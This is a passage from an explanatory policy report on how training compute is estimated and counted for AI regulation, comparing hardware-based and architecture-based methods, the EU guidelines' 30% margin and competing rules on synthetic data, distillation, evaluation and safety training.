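Applying one model's utilisation to another is risky. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports training a family of Romanian language models on the same four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, ran at about an eighth of the chips' peak speed. Mid-sized models reached about half, and the largest, with 6 billion parameters, fell well below that. In the Thomson project, the team split the large model's layers across eight groups of chips during continued pre-training but did not split the small model's. Splitting a model usually lowers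 utilisation because chips spend more time exchanging data and waiting for one another.

The measurements were also noisy for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues give 56.3% ± 19.3 percentage points for the second stage, so its training compute could be from 9.2 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 85% for continued pre-training is a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues mention 6PD as a cross-check, with P as active parameters, but give no result. Their budget for this stage was 200 billion tokens, so the formula gives:

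6 × (17 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) ≈ 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about a twelfth of the figure in the table and implies a utilisation of about 7%. Full recomputation would raise utilisation only to about 9%. The sequences were 8,192 tokens long, so attention can't explain the gap either.

Chen and colleagues don't say how they measured the 85%, but it is most likely the share of time the chips were busy, which Nvidia's monitoring software calls GPU utilisation. As a share of peak speed, 85% would be extraordinarily high. When Pedersen and colleagues ran only 16-bit matrix multiplication for 50 minutes on a GB200, a close relative of the B200, it achieved about 55% of peak speed.

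Replacing the pre-training figure with 2.0 × 10^22 would halve the total to about 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The figures for other stages may be too high for the same reason, particularly reinforcement learning, where some of the chips generate text and typically use little of their peak speed. The company's own training still falls far short of 10^25 FLOP. Chen and colleagues calculated that even 100% utilisation would give a total of only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. For a model near a threshold, however, a twofold error could change whether it is covered.

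The number of chips needs checking too. The Thomson report's compute table lists 64 chips for preference training of the large model, but another part of the report lists 128 as typical. The difference hardly affects the total, because preference training makes up only about 1% of it, but a developer should still take N from the records of the actual run.

### Shared chips and failed chips

Hardware records are harder to interpret when several jobs share a chip because, according to Erben and colleagues, utilisation can't be measured separately for each process. If the law counts one activity but not another, a provider may have to run them on separate chips, which can slow training because the chips have to exchange more data. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques from the definition of training compute.

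Chen and colleagues compared two ways of allocating chips for reinforcement learning. One used 64 chips for both training and text generation, and the other used 64 for training and another 32 for generation. The second arrangement cut the time per training step by 13% but used 50% more chips, so the chip-time per step rose by about 30% for the same batch of work. An estimate that assumed the same utilisation for both arrangements would show about 30% more compute for the second, even though the amount of arithmetic had barely changed.

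A developer also can't log chips it has no access to, such as those running another company's model when the developer uses it through an online service to generate training data. If the operations on those chips count toward training compute, the developer needs another way to estimate them.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, according to Erben and colleagues, and training may have to stop and restart. Separate logs for every chip would be huge and full of interruptions. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators instead accept aggregate figures: the average number of chips taking part, average utilisation and total running time.

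The averages used in the estimate, including MFU, have to cover the same period as the running time. If MFU is 21% during steady training but 18% with restarts included, multiplying the steady figure by the whole running time would overstate compute by about 17%. The effect can be much smaller. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours lowered MFU by about 1% during the training of Llama 3.

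### Why Erben and colleagues prefer this method

Erben and colleagues recommend hardware-based measurement as the main method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and protects trade secrets. A new technique may need a new formula for calculating compute from the model's architecture, but chips running it still produce the same records of time and utilisation. Developers also tend to consider utilisation less sensitive than a model's architecture or dataset size. Cloud companies could confirm roughly how many chips a customer used without learning anything about the model.

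One proposal for verification would have developers keep cluster specifications for each training phase, running times, measured utilisation rates and an explanation of their assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, calls the architecture formula more precise and often preferable, and suggests multiplying chip-days by peak speed for a first assessment.

Hardware records are most reliable for the number of chips, the running time and the peak speed, because an outsider could check these. Utilisation is harder to check, since it depends on an operation count or on measurements inside the developer's cluster. A regulator can sometimes do without a utilisation figure by assuming 100%. A training run that used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours, all in 16-bit arithmetic, cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP on those chips. For 8-bit arithmetic, the limit is half as many hours. Above these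 limits, the regulator needs to know the utilisation and how the developer measured it.

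## How far the two methods agree and how much error is allowed

When developers publish enough information for both methods, the two estimates are usually within a factor of two of each other. Erben and colleagues compared the estimates for 23 models in Epoch AI's database and found that they differed on average by a factor of about 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

A regression of one set of estimates on the other gave an R² of 0.897, where 1 would mean that either estimate perfectly predicts the other. A model with a high estimate by one method therefore tends to have a high estimate by the other, but the two estimates could still be far apart, because R² would also be 1 if every hardware-based figure were double the architecture-based one.

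The standard deviation is more informative. Erben and colleagues appear to divide the higher estimate by the lower, so the ratio can't fall below 1. If so, an average of 1.4 with such a wide spread means the two estimates differed by a factor of roughly 2.5 or more for at least one of the 23 models. For most of the others, the factor was probably below 1.4. Erben and colleagues also cite a 2022 analysis by Sevilla and others, in which the methods differed by at most a factor of two even when some inputs were guesses. The newer comparison suggests that larger gaps occur.

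Some of the agreement may also come from shared errors. When utilisation is calculated from the model's operation count, any mistake in that count affects both estimates.

### Reporting both estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that regulators compare their geometric mean with the threshold. The geometric mean is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together:

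G = √(C₁ · C₂)

The geometric mean differs from both estimates by the same factor. If one estimate is 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other is 2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 10^25, which is twice the lower estimate and half the higher one. The ordinary average would be 1.25 × 10^25. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is about 18% above the lower one and 15% below the higher one.

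Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates is a sensible compromise when nobody knows which is better. But a large gap usually means that an input is wrong or that the estimates cover different work, and averaging doesn't reveal which. A developer could also halve the result by understating one estimate by a factor of four.

The annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, probably by mistake. The harmonic mean of two different numbers is always lower than the geometric mean. For example, estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 have a geometric mean of 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and a harmonic mean of 9.9 × 10^24, just below it.

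Erben and colleagues round the 18% up to 20% and use it as the threshold for another rule. Developers would not have to track operations in detail if those operations together used less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They reason that such amounts are lost in the measurement error anyway. That isn't quite right, because measurement error can go in either direction, while leaving work out always lowers the total.

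The European Commission did not adopt dual reporting. Its guidelines let providers choose either method.

### DeepSeek-V3: choosing the peak speed

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which published the inputs for both methods in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and this pre-training took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The architecture formula gives:

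6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The H800 is a version of the H100 that complies with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 has slower connections between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic. Neither restriction affects peak 16-bit and 8-bit speeds, so the H100's figures of 989 and 1,978 trillion FLOP/s should apply.

At the 16-bit peak, 2.664 million hours would allow 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so the formula's result implies a utilisation of 35%. At the 8-bit peak, the maximum is 1.9 × 10^25 and the implied utilisation is 17%.

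DeepSeek ran most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit and kept some sensitive parts, including attention and the output layer, in higher precision. The 8-bit peak is therefore closer to the chips' real limit. But much of the chips' capacity went to other work, such as communication, which took up 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, and faster arithmetic does not speed up data movement.

An outsider who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation might well assume 40%, the middle of the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI considers typical for large training runs. The answer would then depend on the peak speed:

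| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training | Result (FLOP) | Relative to 6PD |
|---|---|---|
| 6PD with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1 |
| Zhao and colleagues' operations per token × tokens | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.13 |
| Chip-hours × 16-bit peak × 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.15 |
| Chip-hours × 8-bit peak × 40% | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |

The two hardware-based estimates use the same chip-hours and utilisation but differ by a factor of two because they use different peaks. The 16-bit peak is less appropriate, but it gives an estimate much closer to the architecture-based figures, probably because typical utilisation figures come largely from 16-bit training. With the 8-bit peak and the 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumed for its own examples, the estimate would be 9.5 × 10^24, just below the systemic-risk threshold.

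The second row of the table comes from a more detailed count by Zhao and colleagues, who put training compute at 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. Multiplying the number of active parameters by six gives 222 billion. Attention probably accounts for most of the difference.

The chip-hours may not be an independent check on the token count. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 H800 hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the published total of 2.664 million hours. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from this rate instead of adding up job records. If the token count were 20% too high, both estimates would be 20% too high and would still agree.

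The chip-hours and tokens also have to cover the same work. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists another 119,000 hours for extending the model's context length and 5,000 for post-training. Using the full 2.788 million hours with only the pre-training tokens would add about 5% to the gap.

### Model H: a tenfold gap

The methods disagree far more about one of the European Commission's own reference models. Model H is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. The European Commission uses the 16-bit peak and carries over the 50% utilisation it assumed for Model B, an image generator:

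(370,000 × 3,600) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines give this as 6.5 × 10^23. They don't name the model, but it is very likely Llama 3.2 1B, because Meta's model card, *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip and 1.23 billion parameters.

The card also says that Meta trained the model on up to 9 trillion tokens, which is enough for the architecture formula:

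6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This figure is a tenth of the European Commission's. It would move Model H from the highest compute of the eight reference models to the lowest, and from above the 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models to below it. The two figures would agree only if the chips had run at about 5% of their peak speed.

Low utilisation probably explains part of the gap, but it would have to be about 5% to explain all of it, which would be very low. At 25%, the average that Pedersen and colleagues found across Nvidia's research jobs, the hardware-based estimate would still be 3.3 × 10^23, five times the formula's result.

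Distillation could explain some of the rest. During pre-training, Meta used logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, from two larger models as targets for the small one. The larger models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and producing their logits takes forward passes that are not included in 6PD for the small model.

Meta lists 86,000 hours of logit generation separately from the training hours but doesn't divide them between the 1B and 3B models. Running both of the larger models that generated the logits takes about 156 billion operations per token. Even at full 16-bit speed, 86,000 hours would cover only about 2 trillion tokens, or 4 trillion in 8-bit. Meta may have run the larger models on only part of the data, or used mostly the smaller of the two. Otherwise, the 370,000 training hours must include some of the logit generation.

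Pruning is another possible cause of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Meta removed parameters from a larger model and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. If the training hours include a period when the model was larger, the final parameter count understates its size during that period. But to account for the whole gap at 40% utilisation, the model would have needed an average of nearly 10 billion parameters over the 9 trillion tokens.

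Meta's token count also covers only pre-training, while its training hours may include later fine-tuning. The model card gives the count as "up to" 9 trillion tokens, so the real number could be lower, which would widen the gap.

The 50% utilisation looks like the weakest input, so the European Commission's figure is probably too high, but the card doesn't contain enough information to say by how much. The geometric mean of the two estimates, 2.1 × 10^23, would put Model H above the indicator but wouldn't resolve any of these questions. There is no sign that Meta misstated its figures, although the gap between the estimates is close to the tenfold difference that Erben and colleagues would treat as evidence of non-compliance.

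### The European Commission's 30% margin

Under the guidelines, a provider may use any estimation method if, in the provider's "best judgement", the result is accurate within an overall margin of 30%. The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so if a provider reports 10^25 FLOP, the actual amount should be between 7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Because the standard is "best judgement", compliance depends on what the provider believed as well as on how accurate the figure was. The European Commission says precise estimates can be difficult, for instance before training has finished. A provider whose honest forecast turns out to be 50% too low has therefore not necessarily broken the rule. It still has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainties so the Commission can check whether the judgement was reasonable. A provider that had measured 45% utilisation but assumed 30%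 would have a hard time defending its estimate.

The margin applies to the total, so a provider can be quite unsure about the compute used in a small stage. Suppose a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, give or take 5%, and 10^24 FLOP for a later stage, give or take 100%. In the worst case, the combined error is about 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP, or 14.5% of the total.

The 30% margin affects a model's legal status only near a threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, the uncertain range runs from a reported 7.7 × 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^25. Outside this range, the true amount could be 30% higher or lower than reported without crossing the threshold. DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 is well below the range, so for its pre-training the choice between 6PD and the more detailed count makes no legal difference. The equivalent range around the 10^23 indicator includes two of the European Commission's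 reference models, B and C.

The guidelines' annex on training compute does not ask providers to add the error margin to their estimate before comparing it with the threshold. A provider with a best estimate of 9 × 10^24 can therefore treat its model as below 10^25, although the actual amount could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Providers can also choose the method, so a provider with plausible estimates on either side of the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower one. The best-judgement test should rule that out if the provider has better evidence for the higher estimate, but an outsider would find this hard to prove.

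The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is large compared with this 30% margin. If a provider reports the lower of two such estimates and the higher one is right, the error is 40% of the reported figure, which is too much. If it reports the higher and the lower one is right, the error is 29%, which is just acceptable. The geometric mean stays within 30% of both estimates until they are about 1.7 times apart. A provider with no reason to trust one method more could therefore voluntarily report the geometric mean, as Erben and colleagues propose, as long as it has first looked for the cause of the gap.

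### The Frontier Model Forum's 5% rule

The Frontier Model Forum recommends a much smaller tolerance, but for a narrower purpose. It would accept approximations that together change total compute by less than 5%, such as leaving minor operations out of an architecture-based calculation. Its examples include embeddings, layer normalisation (which rescales values between steps) and the small networks that assign tokens to experts.

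The 5% rule, which has no official standing, covers simplifications that a developer makes on purpose, while the EU's official 30% margin covers error in the final estimate from all causes. A developer could satisfy both by leaving out 3% of the operations and estimating the rest with 15% uncertainty.

Plain 6PD doesn't always meet the Forum's stricter 5% limit. It leaves out about 11% of the operations that Zhao and colleagues count for DeepSeek-V3, and about 6% for Llama 3.1 405B. Both errors are well within 30%, but under the Forum's rule a developer would have to add the attention term. The developer would also need to do at least one detailed calculation, or work out an upper limit for the missing operations, to know that a shortcut's error stays below 5%.

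## The competing rules for what counts

Two developers can measure their compute accurately and still report different totals if they include different work. Four documents from 2024 and 2025 offer general rules for what to include, but only one of them, the European Commission's guidelines, is official.

### Four general tests

The oldest rules come from industry. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on 2 May 2024 to help developers apply compute thresholds consistently, although the Forum would prefer thresholds based directly on capabilities. The brief lists principles instead of a single test. Broadly, the Forum counts the operations that trained the final model and excludes side work, such as versions the developer abandoned.

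One of the brief's principles limits how many models a developer reports. If several variants of the same foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months, using private benchmarks or its own judgement to choose it. This saves work, but the best variant overall may not be the most dangerous one. The brief acknowledges that variants can have qualitatively different capabilities.

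The European Commission wrote its guidelines to help companies work out whether the AI Act's duties apply to them. It held a month-long public consultation and took advice from outside experts. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, including anything that directly contributes to parameter updates. The exceptions cover purely diagnostic work, compute that helped only by teaching people something, and the training of certain helper models. The Commission may change these exceptions as technology evolves.

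Under the guidelines, providers "need not" include these items, so two providers could do identical work, report different totals and both comply.

The guidelines' general rule is based on an activity's effect, so it also differs slightly from recital 111 of the Act, which covers activities "intended to enhance" capabilities. For example, the Commission lets providers leave out a failed experiment in generating training data, even though it was meant to improve the model, because only its lessons were useful.

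Erben and colleagues want compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They propose two questions for any computation whose status is unclear:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state?

Computation counts if the answer to either question is yes. The second question covers computation that changes no parameters but is useful only for training one particular model. Their example is Tülu 405B, an openly documented model from the research institute AllenAI, which was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. AllenAI collected answers from several models and used another model to score them. It then calculated how likely Tülu was, before this stage of training, to give each answer. Calculating these probabilities counts because they are of no use for training any other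 model, but producing the answers and scores doesn't count because other developers could reuse them.

Erben and colleagues call their approach inclusionary by default, but it includes by default only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates. Other work counts only if it qualifies under the second question. Their test is therefore narrower than its name suggests, and it is narrower than the Commission's on synthetic data.

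*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest rules. The three researchers work at MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and did not write for a particular law. They mainly want to make the count hard to manipulate. They would include all of a developer's compute and technical costs "upstream" of the final AI system, meaning the model and the software around it. Curating data and testing the system count, but staff time and buying chips do not. Multiplications by zero also count if the chips performed them.

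Casper and colleagues allow two main exemptions, one for work done only to reduce risks to society and one for openly available resources that the developer obtained for free. They exempt free resources because their origins are often poorly documented and anyone can use them. They warn that a developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource, so regulators might still count anything the developer released in roughly the six months before the project began.

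### Itemised reports and a cost threshold

Casper and colleagues would also require a report that auditors can check, with an entry for each activity. Each entry would include:

- what the activity was and why the developer did it
- whether it relied on open resources
- whether its only purpose was to reduce risk
- how the developer calculated or estimated the cost and compute
- the resulting figures

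The EU notification requires only one total and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. With an itemised report, a regulator that disagreed with an exclusion could add the item back, and regulators in different countries could apply their own rules to the same entries. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports would be a burden and that sharing sensitive details with regulators creates security risks.

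One proposal sets separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that passing either would trigger the rules. A developer can often trade one for the other. For example, text generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute, so a company close to the compute threshold could pay people to write text instead, which is expensive but uses no compute. A cost threshold also helps when a developer pays to use another company's model, because the developer may not know how many operations its requests took but does have an invoice.

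New York's legislators dropped the $100 million cost test from the RAISE Act. One weakness of a fixed dollar threshold is that the same training run becomes cheaper as chips improve.

### The 20% rule

The 20% rule from Erben and colleagues spares developers from tracking minor work in detail. A developer would certify that all the techniques it had not reported separately had a combined total below the limit, without giving a figure for each.

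The study doesn't make clear whether the developer should add an allowance for the untracked work to its total. Without one, a developer whose true total was 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP could leave out 2 × 10^24, report 8.1 × 10^24, and appear to fall below the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

Erben and colleagues argue that errors of this size matter little because compute thresholds work on a scale of powers of ten. That is true for most models. The bigger problem is that a technique's share of compute doesn't reliably show how much it improves the model. In their example, the preference training of Tülu took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training, yet it raised the average score across a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

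Reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written in 2025 with policy writers from Google DeepMind, describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71%. This stage used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or roughly 17% of the two together. Under the 20% rule, DeepSeek could have left the whole stage out of its detailed tracking, provided it left out little else. A regulator could ask about the stage only if it knew the stage existed and suspected that it mattered.

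The 20% limit is also four times the Frontier Model Forum's limit for approximations. With a limit nearer 5%, developers still wouldn't have to track a stage as small as Tülu's preference training, but they would have to report one like R1-Zero's.

### Narrow or broad counting

If a rule excludes any type of work, developers can shift compute there to avoid counting it. This is the main argument for broad rules. Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important case, because a narrow count can leave out a compute-intensive teacher model used to train a student that needs little compute. Erben and colleagues, whose own rules are narrower, concede that any definition gives developers an incentive to choose designs that comply technically but defeat its purpose. The incentive is stronger because developers report their own compute figures. Ansari points out that a developer could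 also avoid a threshold by splitting training across reporting boundaries.

A narrow count may also become less informative over time. According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers have since relied more on other uses of compute, some of which aren't included in a simple sum of pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI uses that sum for its own estimates, so its figure for a model can be lower than the one the provider must report to the Commission, even if both are accurate.

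The main difficulty with broad rules is attributing compute to particular models. Suppose a company uses 10^24 FLOP to develop a better way to filter data, then applies the method to four models. It could count the full amount for each model, a quarter for each, or everything for the first, and no technical fact determines which is right. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable, because a company's research is never fully separate from its products. They rely on itemised reports to reveal such choices.

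Even perfect records wouldn't solve the whole problem, because, as Erben and colleagues point out, nobody can reliably convert the compute spent on a helper model into an improvement in the main model. Epoch AI likewise says that the effects of different kinds of compute, and how they interact, are poorly understood. Counting more activities therefore doesn't necessarily make the total a better measure of capability, though it does make the total harder to manipulate.

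Broad rules can also discourage useful work. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission from mid-2025 in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a proposal to count the compute of later modifications toward the original model's total. If the original took 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, a safety update of 2 × 10^22 would push the total past the EU threshold, and a company might skip the update to avoid the extra duties. The submission came from an interested party that also wanted the threshold raised to 10^26, but the incentive is real for models just below the current threshold.

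Rules that count fewer activities aren't always easier to apply. A provider that estimates compute from chip records has to separate out any activity it excludes, so it may find it simpler to count work that the guidelines let it leave out.

A broad test with a short list of exceptions seems better for the EU than a list of included techniques, because the Act specifies a cumulative amount of compute and a list of techniques would quickly go out of date. But the exceptions have to be small or hard to exploit, and the one for distillation may be neither. Casper and colleagues read the Commission's draft as counting the compute used to train teacher models, but the final guidelines let providers exclude it.

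Regulators could avoid much of this argument by applying duties to companies instead of models, an option Epoch AI raises. A rule based on a company's total yearly spending on AI development, for instance, would not require anyone to divide shared research among models. California's heaviest duties already depend on both a developer's revenue and the compute of a single model.

### Evaluation and red-teaming

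Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it behaves. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can find weaknesses. Both require running the model, sometimes for long periods, but neither changes its parameters.

The European Commission lets providers leave out both as long as they are purely diagnostic. If a developer collects the harmful answers that red-teaming produced and trains the model to avoid them, the red-teaming has created training data and is no longer purely diagnostic. The two questions from Erben and colleagues give a similar result, because the harmful answers depend on the current state of the model.

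Casper and colleagues divide testing by its purpose. A developer would count the compute used to run a coding benchmark to see whether its model had improved, but could exempt the compute used to test for national security risks. One test can serve both purposes. An evaluation of hacking ability, for example, measures both a risk and the model's programming skill.

Evaluations usually use little compute, because testing needs only forward passes. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process 500 billion tokens in tests to use 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the EU threshold. That is 500,000 test runs of a million tokens each. The main argument for excluding evaluations is that counting them would give a developer just below the threshold a reason to test less.

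### Training done only to reduce risk

Training a model to refuse criminal requests is harder to classify, because it does change the parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that accounting rules don't discourage it, but only if it does not also improve capabilities. They would also require a rigorous justification that auditors can check, because companies may present ordinary capability work as safety work, a practice known as "safetywashing".

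Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety training. They argue that it is often hard to distinguish from capability training, that safety techniques can make a model more capable, and that exemptions would make the definition of cumulative compute less coherent. For example, a model that learns to refuse requests for help with a chemical weapon may also get better at recognising what a chemistry question is really about. It would be very hard for a developer to prove that the training had no such effect, so few training runs might qualify for exclusion under the strict condition. Filtering illegal images out of a dataset, another of Casper and colleagues' examples, is a much clearer case for exclusion.

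Under the EU guidelines, safety training counts because it directly updates the parameters. Recital 111 focuses on purpose, so a provider could still argue that training meant only to reduce risk doesn't count. Only the Court of Justice could settle that question. California's definition has no exception for safety training.

| Rules | What counts in general | Evaluation and red-teaming | Training done only to reduce risk |
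|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operations that trained the final model | Not mentioned | Counts, as there is no exemption |
| European Commission | All compute that contributed to capabilities | May be left out if purely diagnostic | Counts |
| Erben and colleagues | Parameter updates, and inputs that depend on the model's current state | Left out unless the results feed into training | Counts |
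| Casper and colleagues | Everything spent upstream of the final system | Counts, unless done only to reduce risk | Exempt if it doesn't improve capabilities |

For most models, the exemption would change the total very little. Erben and colleagues estimate that all the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of its pre-training compute, and safety training would have been only part of that. Such a small reduction hardly justifies auditing each developer's motives. The share could grow as developers use more compute for post-training, but that would also give them more reason to label capability work as safety work.

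Regulators could also protect safety updates by checking their results. According to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had a category of "safely derived models". A provider that modified a model that had already gone through the code's risk process would not have to repeat the safety measures under certain conditions. One condition was that the new version scored no higher than the original on leading benchmarks of general capability. This approach makes the developer's purpose less important, but it only helps with models that regulators already cover.

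### Work on a common standard

No standards body appears to be writing a rule for counting training operations. The European Commission decided to see how the code of practice worked before starting on standards for general-purpose models, according to *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025). As a result, companies could lack legal certainty until at least 2030. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a page last updated in July 2025, tracks the joint committee on AI of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The committee is currently working on the Act's provisions for high-risk systems.

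International bodies are working on related subjects. In June 2026, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42112, a technical specification on making machine-learning training more efficient (ISO, 2026). Since 2024, the engineering association IEEE has been developing P7100, a standard for reporting the environmental effects of training and running AI systems. It will include measurements of "compute intensity", such as energy use, and methods for separating AI computing from other data-centre work.

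A second IEEE project, approved in September 2025, addresses what counts more directly. The *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement* will define the boundaries of the training process for companies calculating their carbon emissions. Regulators could borrow parts of that definition, but probably not all of it. A failed run uses as much electricity as a successful one of the same size, so it makes sense for a carbon standard to include work that a measure of capability might leave out.

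CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants better oversight and has called on ISO, IEEE and the US standards agency NIST to develop compute accounting standards with large companies. It draws a parallel with financial accounting, where shared principles let investors and lenders compare companies. The industry submission to the Commission also calls for an international method, but mainly to provide legal certainty and keep EU rules in line with industry practice.

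Until a standard exists, providers depend on guidelines that the European Commission can amend or withdraw when technology or experience requires it. Erben and colleagues warn about the effect of such changes on long projects. A provider might plan a model around a training technique that doesn't count, then face systemic-risk duties it had not prepared for if the definition changes before release.

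## Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, such as textbook-style explanations, solved mathematics problems or rewritten web pages. Erben and colleagues divide the compute used for synthetic data into three parts: training the model that generates the data, running that model to produce the data, and training the new model on the result. Human-written text requires only the last of these.

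### How much compute generation takes

A model needs about two operations per active parameter to generate a token. Developers often generate several answers to the same question and keep only the best, a practice called rejection sampling. Generation then takes roughly:

C ≈ 2 · G · T / k

G is the number of active parameters in the generating model, T is the number of tokens the developer keeps, and k is the share of the generated output it keeps. If a developer keeps one sample in ten, k is 0.1 and each kept token takes ten times as much compute to generate as it would if the developer kept everything.

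Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generating them takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Training a new model of the same size once on the kept tokens takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. For models of equal size and a single pass over the data, generation takes more compute than training whenever the developer keeps less than a third of the tokens.

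The formula leaves out the prompts, which the generating model also processes at about 2 · G operations per token. This omission matters little if the software processes a prompt once and generates a hundred answers from it, but it matters more when each prompt contains a long document and produces one short answer.

Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget. GPT-4o generated the data, and OpenAI has not published that model's size, so the percentage must depend on an estimate of it. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because an unusually large fraction of its training data was synthetic.

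Some newer synthetic data is harder to measure. The developers of Kimi K2, released in 2025, used models to generate entire training environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI doesn't say what share of compute went to this work and notes that current counting rules don't capture it neatly.

### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission tells providers to count the forward passes that generated any synthetic data that is "not publicly accessible", including data they discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to select the 10.

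Providers need not count:

- compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data
- experiments in generating synthetic data that fail and whose results the developer discards
- compute used to train the parent model in distillation, usually called the teacher

These rules matter for the 10^25 threshold. A provider can probably leave generation out of the narrower count used for the 10^23 indicator.

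The difference between a discarded sample and a failed experiment is not always clear. Suppose a company tries ten ways of generating mathematics problems, produces the same amount of data with each, and trains only on the output of the best one. It could describe the other nine as failed experiments and leave out 90% of the compute used to generate the data. A regulator could reply that the company generated ten batches and selected one, as in the Commission's example.

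The company's argument is stronger if it stopped using the nine methods because they didn't work and learned only that from them. It is weaker if the company pooled all the problems and a scoring program happened to give the highest scores to those from one method. Records made before the selection would help show which happened.

### Data the developer publishes itself

The exemption for public data depends on whether people can access the data, and the guidelines don't specify who must have published it. Read literally, they would let a provider use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a dataset, put it online, train on it and leave all of that compute out of its reported total.

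The European Commission's reason for the exemption is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer collects from the web, but a developer can easily recognise a dataset it generated itself. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* page also points toward counting data a developer generates itself, because the recital covers activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities. A provider generating its own training data has that intention, unlike a stranger who posts synthetic text online.

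Casper and colleagues exempt open resources only if the developer obtained them for free from others. Their suggested six-month rule would still count a developer's own recent releases, whether datasets or half-finished models. They define a developer to include companies in a formal partnership, so having a partner publish the data wouldn't avoid the rule.

The six-month rule would stop the simplest version of this trick. A developer could still publish a dataset and wait seven months, since good mathematics problems don't go out of date quickly. The main deterrent would then be commercial, because competitors could train on the same data for free.

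Generating data with an open model differs from using an open dataset because running the model uses the developer's own compute. Under Casper and colleagues' rules, a developer who downloads an open model doesn't have to count the compute used to train it, but does have to count the forward passes that generate the data. Those forward passes also count under the EU guidelines if the output stays private.

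### Data bought from others

A developer can generate data with another company's model through a paid online interface, or buy a finished dataset. If the data isn't public, the EU counts the compute used to generate it toward the developer's training compute. But the developer may not know how large the model was or how many samples the seller discarded. Even a single answer from an online service may be the best of several that the service generated internally.

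The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, would have allowed developers to use reasonable estimates when precise information was impractical to obtain, provided that they documented their method. The final annex has no such passage, but its general 30% margin leaves room for estimates.

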